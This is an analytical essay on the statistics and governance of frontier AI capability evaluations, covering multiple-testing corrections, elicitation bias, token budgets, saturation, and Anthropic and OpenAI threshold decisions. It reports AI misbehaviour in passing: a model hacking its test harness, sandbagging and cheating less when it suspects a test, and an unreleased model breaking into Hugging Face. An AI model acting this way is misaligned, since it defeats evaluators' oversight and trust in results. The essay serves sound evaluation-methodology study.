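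Scoring a model by its average result rather than its best can change whether it reaches a test's cutoff. In one of its AI research tests, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to speed up the training of a small language model, with a cutoff of an average speedup of 4×. Opus 4 averaged 2.99×, which was below the cutoff, although its best result was above 4×. The best result seems a better measure of what the model could contribute, because a researcher can time every version of the code and keep the fastest.

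Test setups raise the same issue. When Anthropic used a new scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), Opus 4.6 achieved a 427× speedup on a different programming task, above the cutoff of 300×. The speedup with the standard setup was less than half that, so it was below the cutoff. Attackers can use whichever setup works best, so developers should test with the best setup too. But they should choose it on one set of tasks and measure the score on another, or part of the apparent gain will be luck.

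Developers also choose among snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. In its cards for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 5, Anthropic reports the highest score from any snapshot on each automated biological test, to estimate the most the model can do. The highest of several noisy scores will usually be too high. If five snapshots are equally capable and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 8 points, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average.

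This bias makes threshold decisions more cautious, but it is a bigger problem when comparing models. With the same standard error, a model tested at eight snapshots would score about 5 points higher on average than an equally capable one tested at three, so developers should publish the number of snapshots next to the score.

### Errors over many releases

New models now arrive every few weeks, and each release is another chance to make a mistake. Anthropic published a system card for Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and three more system cards by 24 July.

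Suppose a developer releases five models that are above a threshold, and each has an independent 10% chance of a missed crossing. There is a 41% chance that at least one of them goes out without the required safeguards. But the chance that the developer misses all five is only one in 100,000. Over a series of releases, a developer is more likely to make a mistake at some point and less likely to keep making it. That reassurance depends on independence, though. A developer that reuses a flawed test will probably repeat the same mistake. (Sequential designs can limit the total error across repeated tests, but they don't repair a flawed test either.)

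Errors can also build up through comparisons. If a developer asks only whether each new model is much more capable than the last, it can cross a threshold in steps that are each too small to notice. The creative biology scores show how this could happen:

| Model | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.41 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.45 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.488 | +0.04 |
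| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.488 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.524 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.603 | +0.08 |

Opus 4 scored similarly to Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic treated this as weak evidence that Opus 4 was below the higher biological threshold. Anthropic reported margins of ±0.10 for Sonnet 3.7 and ±0.08 for Opus 4. If these are 95% margins of error, and the later scores were about as precise, none of the steps in the table would be statistically significant, but the total rise of 0.19 would be. Some of that rise may come from a change in reporting, since the Opus 4 figure is for the released model and the later cards give the highest score across several versions.

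Anthropic warned that this kind of comparison can have a "frog-boiling effect", so it did not treat the test as strong evidence that a model was safe. It also had little else to compare the scores with. Biology PhDs averaged 14% on a subset of the questions, and every model in the table was already far above that. Anthropic dropped the test when it assessed Mythos Preview, saying that expert testing had superseded it.

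One remedy is to measure performance gains from the last model that had a full assessment. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers may decide in advance on a performance gain, or a length of time, that triggers a fuller assessment. If the gain were measured from the previous release, a developer with a 10-point trigger could release five models in a row, each 5 points better than the last, and never reach it.

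Anthropic now often compares a new model with its most capable one, which also guards against gradual drift. It found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biological tests, or slightly better, but judged Opus 5 less capable overall. This was partly because of a protein design experiment in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run, while Opus 5 did not do so in either of its two runs. The company ran no new uplift trials or expert tests with Opus 5 because it did not think the model advanced the frontier. This is an efficient way to assess a weaker model, but if Anthropic failed to recognize that Mythos 5 had crossed a threshold, it could have made the same mistake with Opus 5.

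### What the standard corrections correct

Statisticians have several standard methods for handling many tests at once. These methods start from a p-value for each test, which here is the probability that a model with true ability exactly at the cutoff would score at least as high as the tested model did.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across ten tests below 5%, the developer counts a result as positive only if its p-value is below 0.5%. This works no matter how the tests are correlated.

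*Holm's method* orders the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and can identify more positive results. But if one positive result is enough to trigger safeguards, the two methods reach the same decision, because both compare the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten.

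Methods that control the *false discovery rate* limit the expected share of positive results that are false. The usual one, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.5%, the second smallest with 1%, the third with 1.5%, and so on. It finds the largest p-value within its limit, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as positive. Suppose the five smallest are 0.8%, 1.1%, 1.4%, 1.9% and 2.4%, and the rest are large. Bonferroni and Holm would count none of the results as positive, but this procedure would count five. The procedure suits a developer screening hundreds of skills to decide which ones its experts should look at more closely.

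All three methods limit false alarms by requiring stronger evidence that the model is dangerous. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has about 46% power at the 0.5% level. If a model is dangerous in a way that only one of the ten tests can detect, Bonferroni raises that test's chance of missing it from 20% to about 54%. For thresholds meant to prevent mass deaths, the reduction in false alarms usually doesn't justify the higher chance of missing a dangerous model.

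A developer can apply the same correction to missed crossings, but whether it is needed depends on the rule for declaring a model safe. If the model has to score low on every test, no correction is necessary. A model that is over the line on one test is cleared only if that test misses it, so if the test misses 5% of such models, the whole set misses at most 5%. If one low score is enough to clear the model, as with LAB-Bench, each added test raises the chance of a miss. Four independent tests that each miss 5% of dangerous models would together miss about 19%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer should allow each test to miss only about 1.25%.

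Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing across four of their laboratory tasks, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative. That is a good reason to report each result separately, but four independent tests still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive when the models make no difference. The decision did not matter for the full group, where none of the four results was significant even without a correction. Among the participants who attended regularly, the result for growing cells had a p-value of 0.025, which would not have been significant after a Bonferroni correction.

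### When to pool the tests

Instead of judging each test separately, a developer can combine the scores and make one judgement. This table compares the two approaches for ten independent tests. The simplest form of pooling takes the average of the ten scores, after putting them on a common scale:

| Model | Any test positive, no correction | Any test positive, Bonferroni | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
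| Harmless (false alarms) | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Slightly over the line on all ten (30% power on each test) | 97% | 53% | 97% |
| Well over the line on only one (80% power on that test) | 87% | 49% | 20% |

Averaging works very well for a model that is slightly over the line on every test: it is as sensitive as the uncorrected rule, with an eighth of the false alarms. But it usually misses a model with a single dangerous skill, because nine ordinary scores pull the average down.

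Pooling test results is better when the tests are imperfect measures of the same ability, such as ten sets of questions about laboratory troubleshooting. When each test covers a different route to serious harm, the developer should judge each result separately and accept more false alarms.

The *hierarchical model* that Hong and colleagues fitted to their trial data assumes that the effect of AI help is broadly similar, but not identical, across tasks. It therefore pulls the estimate for each task towards the average, most strongly for tasks with little data. It also allows for differences in skill between participants.

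The raw ratio for the trial's main outcome was 0.79. Using the results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues instead estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That interval is about half as wide as the raw one on a logarithmic scale. Narrowing it that much would otherwise have taken roughly four times as many participants.

The researchers chose this model after the trial, by checking which of several candidates best predicted data not used to fit them. A developer that wants to base a release decision on such a model should specify it before seeing the results. The developer should also look at the raw score for each task, because the model will pull an unusually high score in one dangerous skill towards the average, whether the skill is real or the score is due to chance.

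## When a test score misstates the capability

The error rates so far assume that a test is right on average, so that a developer who ran enough tasks would find the model's true success rate. But if poor prompts or a tight budget hold the model back on every task, the score will be too low no matter how many tasks the developer runs.

### Ten points too low

Suppose a model can solve 55% of tasks with the best elicitation, which puts it over the 50% cutoff. But the developer's elicitation is mediocre, so the model solves only 45% when the developer tests it.

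| Tasks | Usual 95% interval around a score of 45% | Missed crossing, weak elicitation | Missed crossing, good elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 30% to 60% | 79% | 31% |
| 168 | 37% to 53% | 92% | 11% |
| 420 | 40% to 50% | 98% | 2% |

Adding tasks makes an evaluation less likely to miss a threshold crossing when elicitation is good, but almost certain to miss it when elicitation is weak. With weak elicitation, the interval from 42 tasks is wide enough to include the true rate of 55%, but the narrower interval from 168 tasks excludes it.

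Statisticians call the ten-point shortfall *bias*. The typical size of the total error is

√(bias² + standard error²)

For 42 tasks, the total error is √(10² + 7.7²), or 12.6 points. Running four times as many tasks reduces it only to 10.7. If the developer instead improves its prompts enough to halve the shortfall, the total error on the original 42 tasks falls to 9.2 points. With the weak prompts, it could not fall below 10 points however many tasks the developer ran.

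### Getting the model's best work

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an extreme example of a test score understating a model's capability. On a hacking benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt. No plausible number of extra tasks would have revealed that 66-point gap, though GPT-4 Turbo was an early model and newer ones may depend less on their scaffolds.

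Elicitation can also favour one model over another. In Anthropic's tests on a set of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suggested this might be partly because it had tuned the prompts mainly for the older model. Both scores were well below the cutoff of 0.6, so the verdict was probably still correct, but uneven tuning could easily mislead a developer that uses its last model's score as a cutoff.

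Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always stop it from refusing tasks. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the version without safeguards occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic also suspected that some weaknesses its experts found were worse in that version than in the final model.

Even routine software maintenance can change a score. After Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable for a test that both models passed easily. But Opus 4.6 was only 2.8 points below the cutoff on the coding test, and a shift of this size could have put it over.

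### How much the model may spend

Most tests limit how many tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) a model can use on each task. A model that runs out fails the task, even if it could have finished with more.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, reports in *More compute, more capability* that about 8% of its short hacking challenges were solved only when models had a budget of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

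AISI also estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on the hacking challenges from about 2 hours to about 14. These hours are approximate because AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. But a sevenfold increase is far larger than the sampling errors in most of the tests discussed so far.

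The shortfall also seems to grow as models improve. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. Newer models generally gained more from a large budget than older ones did. Similar scores under the same tight limit may therefore hide a real difference between a new model and an older, safer one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores at a range of budgets and comparing models over the same range. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, a developer does not yet know how much the model can do.

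More tokens don't always raise a score. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its token limit on about 81% of its failed tasks in Cybench, another hacking benchmark, yet a much larger budget hardly improved its success rate. Running out of tokens therefore suggests that a score may be too low, but doesn't prove it. Those experiments used limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens, so they don't show whether the model would have improved at the budgets where AISI saw its late successes.

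For a misuse threshold, the relevant token budget is what an attacker could afford. That budget grows as tokens get cheaper, so a test budget that seems generous on release day may look small a year later.

### Leaked answers and unreliable grading

Other errors push scores up. In Anthropic's computational biology tasks for Opus 4, models could sometimes score very highly by finding the answer in published papers or remembering it from training. The tests were meant to measure whether a model could analyse an unfamiliar pathogen, so those scores overstated that ability.

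Models can also cheat on tests. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating and treats the amount it finds as a minimum, because the monitor may miss some attempts. AISI accidentally made one hacking test impossible to solve, and the model tried to break into the testing system instead. Any model that didn't cheat would have scored zero, which a careless developer might have found reassuring.

Grading errors might seem likely to cancel out, but usually they don't. Suppose graders reject a share a of good answers and accept a share b of bad ones. A model whose true success rate is p will score, on average,

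p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

If graders mark 10% of good answers wrong and 10% of bad answers right, a model that should score 85% will average 78%. A capable model gives many more good answers than bad ones, so graders have more chances to mark it down than up. Near 50%, the two kinds of mistake roughly balance. With a cutoff of 82%, as on Anthropic's biological weapons questions, a model would need to be right about 90% of the time to reach the cutoff on average.

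Automatic grading can also misstate a capability. Anthropic says its grader for the DNA screening test may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus. The company plans to drop the test.

### The experts' 22.1%

Many cutoffs are based on human performance, which also has to be measured. For VCT, the cutoff is the average expert score of 22.1%. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) explains that these experts were virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own areas. Their score is low partly because the questions are hard and partly because the version Anthropic uses gives credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

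A different group of virologists would have produced a different average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 virologists took the test and their scores were typically 12 points from the average. The standard error would be 12 / √30, or about 2.2 points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 18% to 26%. Testing the model on more questions would not narrow that interval.

The baseline also depends on which questions a developer uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 VCT questions that don't need images, and gives an expert score of 21.1% for them. That differs from the expert score on the full benchmark by only one point, but a developer that tests its model on part of a benchmark should use the human score for the same part.

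Using the best human score as a reference point, rather than the average, also makes the reference point depend on how many people took the test. In one Anthropic test, a model designs RNA sequences, and one reference point is the best score among 57 human participants. Testing 500 people would usually produce a higher best score, but it wouldn't change what a dangerous model could do.

A baseline set by tired or poorly motivated experts makes the cutoff too low and causes false alarms, while one set by unusually good experts makes it too high and lets models cross the threshold undetected. This hardly matters any more for the Virology Capabilities Test, because Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, well above the expert baseline.

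### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes testing in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks how a model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave, for example by cheating or evading oversight.

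A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and can believe it without acting on it, so this figure does not mean that 96% of the model's capability scores are wrong. Capability tests also measure something different. A set of hacking challenges is usually obviously a test, and a model that is simply trying to do well will get the same score whether or not it notices.

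A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately makes itself look less capable than it is. To do this, it would have to recognise the test, have some reason to do badly, and hide that it was doing badly on purpose. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier AISI report, says that models could sandbag when told to but that there was not yet evidence of them doing it spontaneously. The models in the AISI report are about a year old. The 96% figure suggests that recognising the test is now easy, at least for this model, so the case for trusting a low score has to rest on the model having no reason to do badly or being unable to hide it.

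There is some evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The model cheated 34% of the time on a task designed to tempt it, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work tentative, and it measured willingness to cheat rather than ability. A model that cheats less because it suspects a test might even give a more accurate capability score.

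Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A developer would need to know both to interpret a capability test. If a model could solve 60% of tasks but deliberately failed one in five of those, it would score 48%, just under a cutoff of 50%, and the developer couldn't tell from the score alone that some failures were deliberate.

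### When a test saturates

Rule-out tests eventually stop working because models get good at them. These tests are normally much easier than the real attack, so a model that fails one probably can't carry out the attack, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can. Ho and Berg argue that low scores on biology benchmarks are a good sign, but high scores are highly ambiguous.

Suppose 90% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones would score below the cutoff. A low score then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 18. As models' general capabilities improve, more harmless ones score above the cutoff. Once 90% of harmless models and 95% of dangerous ones do, a high score multiplies the odds of danger by only about 1.06. Nearly every model then gets a high score, so the developer learns almost nothing from one.

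Anthropic meant this when it called the deduplication task "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". VCT could already no longer rule out the capability it tested, because Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, exceeded the expert score. The same was true of AISI's short hacking challenges in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

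When a developer's tests saturate, it has to rely on softer evidence. Anthropic did not run its old AI research tasks on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Its verdict depended most on how the model performed in the staff's daily work, and for some earlier models Anthropic had surveyed employees. The company acknowledged in August that it was less confident in this assessment than before, partly because the tests had saturated.

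Expert ratings of the same model can vary widely. When three chemists rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's threshold assessments as "a function of vibes". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but wants to know what higher number in biology would have led to a different decision.

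Harder tests can restore some of the information lost when models saturate older ones. Anthropic now has a test in which models diagnose real engineering problems that its staff solved. It thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. But models will saturate this test too if they keep improving.

### Lower limits and upper limits

Barnett and Thiergart conclude more generally that tests can set a lower limit on a model's ability, but not the upper limit that a rule-out test needs. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators didn't find the right way to bring it out, and there is no principled method for telling which.

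It seems logically right that a test can show what a model can do but not the most it could do. Leaked answers complicate even the first half of that claim, since a model that remembers a solution may be unable to solve the next problem. But a developer deciding about misuse needs to know what attackers could get out of the model, not the most it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle show this, provided the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out a model's capabilities, but they doubt that current evaluators are good enough.

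Developers can improve their chances of measuring a model's full capability by hiring specialists who know both the model and the subject. They can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples of the dangerous task. If it still fails after that, poor prompting is a much less likely explanation, and the training might also stop a model from sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Attackers can't fine-tune the model unless they have its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so developers lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes them. Fine-tuning also needs examples, which nobody can supply for a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

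The third option is to leave a margin. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the dangerous ability and one above 80% as indicating it. Scores in between required further evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so neither score ruled out the ability. A model capable of scoring just over 80% would have to lose more than 30 points to weak elicitation before its score wrongly ruled out the ability. This margin is ample for a ten-point shortfall but too small for one like GPT-4 Turbo's.

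Engineers call such a margin a guard band, and its size should be based on evidence about elicitation rather than on the number of tasks. If a specialist team's last few weeks of work raised the score by one point, a margin of ten is probably generous. If each week of work still adds five points, the developer doesn't yet know how large a margin it needs.

These measures make a low score much better evidence of safety than Barnett and Thiergart's argument might suggest, especially when the threat is attackers with modest skills. The score is weaker evidence when the threat is a government with its own experts, and weaker still when it is the model itself, which might use abilities that no human managed to elicit. The measures also cover only the methods available at the time of the test. GPT-4 Turbo scored both 5% and 71% without any change to the model, so a released model may need testing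 again when somebody invents a better scaffold.

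## How companies have ruled on borderline models

When tests leave doubt, people at the company still have to decide whether the safeguards apply. Anthropic and OpenAI have made several such decisions since 2025. In some cases they chose caution on fairly thin evidence, and in others they did not. The strength of the evidence explains only part of the difference.

### Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

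Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out this ability, as it had for its earlier models, though it never found that Opus 4 had it. One reason was the uplift ratio of 2.53, slightly below the cutoff of 2.8.

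The decision followed from the policy's burden of proof. Since October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If the company couldn't make that case, the safeguards applied. The significance test in hiring law instead puts the burden on whoever claims a cutoff has been crossed. Opus 4 would have passed that test easily, because its ratio was below the cutoff and so couldn't be significantly above it.

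Anthropic was also able to add the protections and still release Opus 4. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security controls against theft of the model. If they had proved unnecessary, Anthropic would only have spent money and inconvenienced some biologists.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must protect against. It reasoned that mass misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) than from an employee stealing the model. That is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic first had to meet it. Analyzing test error would not reveal this kind of change.

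### From a sixfold buffer to an argument

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 was much closer to a bright line. It specified tests in advance and called for a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the dangerous ones. The company measured the buffer in *effective compute*, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently the algorithms use it.

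The current policy illustrates a year of progress with three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, which together make nine times the effective compute. At that pace, a sixfold buffer would give about ten months of warning. If progress were twice as fast, so that effective compute grew 81-fold in a year, the same buffer would give about five months.

A buffer like this makes close calls much less dangerous, because a model near the warning line is still well short of the real threshold. But it works only if someone can predict how a model's abilities will change with six times the effective compute. Anthropic found that it couldn't, and in October 2024 it dropped the buffer, writing that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large one should be. It also dropped the preset tests, arguing that they might miss new risks or be too conservative,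 and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also keeps a list of the ways it had fallen short of the 2023 rules:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering.
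- The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded, among other lessons, that its policies needed more flexibility. The risk judgment seems right for the three-day delay but less convincing for the missing elicitation, which can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic could report these lapses because the 2023 rules were specific enough to show when it had broken them. It is much harder to tell when a company has failed to make an adequate argument.

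### Asking the staff

The affirmative case became difficult to make for automated research well before Anthropic abandoned it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, says that until February 2026 a model crossed the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who worked remotely. Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue its own goals.

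By the time Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in late 2025, most of its automated tests in this area were saturated, so the company relied on a survey of its employees. The model would count as below the threshold if a majority thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and a majority thought it gave them less than a threefold uplift.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that a model could satisfy this rule and still have a large chance of exceeding the threshold. He argued that if even a quarter of the employees thought the model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be a lot of evidence that it might.

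Some invented numbers show how far wrong a majority rule can go. Suppose Anthropic surveys 20 people. If the model really can do the job, each has a 40% chance of saying so, since many will have used it only for narrow tasks. If it can't, each has a 5% chance of wrongly saying it can. Now suppose five people say yes. That result is about 33 times as likely if the model is above the threshold as if it is below, but the rule counts the model as below. Overall, the rule would miss a model like this about three-quarters of the time. (Colleagues talk to each other, so their answers aren't independent and five yeses would be weaker evidence than this suggests.)

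Greenblatt wanted a lower cutoff, the exact wording of the questions, and respondents who had used the model for more than a week or two. He also wanted harder tests with tasks that take a person a week or two. He still agreed with the verdict that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold. He thought this was very likely, partly because he assumed the model was not a huge step up from earlier ones, but said he would have been much less sure if he had seen only the system card.

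Anthropic announced on 10 February 2026 that Opus 4.6 was also below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When Anthropic had similar trouble ruling out a threshold for Opus 4, that was enough to trigger the safeguards.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not it judged that the model had crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 that same day. This seems a sensible way to handle a borderline case, because wrongly judging that a model is below the threshold does less damage if the company has already done much of the work that crossing it would require.

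Anthropic argued in its February 2026 general risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), an outside reviewer with access to some non-public material, reviewed that argument in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. This doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. But if a company replaces tests with arguments, the closest equivalent to a failed test is an expert reviewer finding the argument inadequate, and Anthropic's current policy attaches no automatic consequence to that.

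### A threshold that kept moving

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 verdict, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the threshold it had been struggling to rule out. The automated-research threshold has changed several times since Anthropic introduced it:

| Date | Version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Significantly advancing AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two separate thresholds: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute |
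| February 2026 | 3.0 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | The same, with a clarification that this means doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, as opposed to doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Doubling the rate of progress, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |

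Under version 3.4, progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November.

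The revisions resolved real ambiguities. Before July, for example, it was unclear whether the threshold would count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other inputs slowed down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that it would not, since the trend might continue. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic no longer has to say whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, even though its models have improved a great deal since Opus 4.6 and some may well have crossed the old threshold. Williams and Freund point out that the company also dropped its commitment to write an affirmative case at that level, although the new risk reports may include some of the same analysis.

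### Another 1.97

The new threshold also soon produced a close call. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, coincidentally the same as Opus 4.5's uplift ratio in the virology trial, which also had a cutoff of 2.

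METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That estimate is about equally compatible with a true factor above 2 and one below it. Anthropic's statement that the factor was "less than 2" may have been its best guess, but it told readers very little.

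People who studied this evidence came to different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, read its published report and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold had probably already been crossed.

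On 9 November, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it said in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

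Counting expected progress makes a missed crossing less likely. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waited for a measured factor of 2 would act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it redacted the material to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

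### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI made its first decision about Astra after only a few days of testing. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of its framework for Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

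As with Opus 4, doubt was enough to trigger protections. OpenAI moved to a definite finding on 1 September. By then it had more evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
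- In sessions led by experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.
- It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

Chance matters very little here, since a model is very unlikely to produce a working exploit for an unknown flaw by luck. It is less certain that the results meet the threshold, which requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The evidence OpenAI described in detail came from one browser, one operating system and V8. The company also paraphrased the threshold as work done "without a person guiding each step", which is a slightly lower bar. Treating those targets as "many" and using the looser paraphrase both made a finding of "Critical" easier to reach, so if OpenAI stretched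 the definition, it did so in the direction of caution.

Later evidence supports the finding. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that Astra and its successor took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI still considers the result consistent with a "Critical" rating for both models.

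It is less clear what the finding required OpenAI to do. The company's framework calls for a halt in development until it has worked out the safeguards a "Critical" model needs. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, but only after a different incident, in which another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. It held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. When it declared Astra "Critical" four days later, it had already chosen its safeguards.

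OpenAI's judgment also failed in the other direction in the Hugging Face incident. The company had chosen which internal work to monitor partly by judging which work was riskiest. It was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI thinks the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

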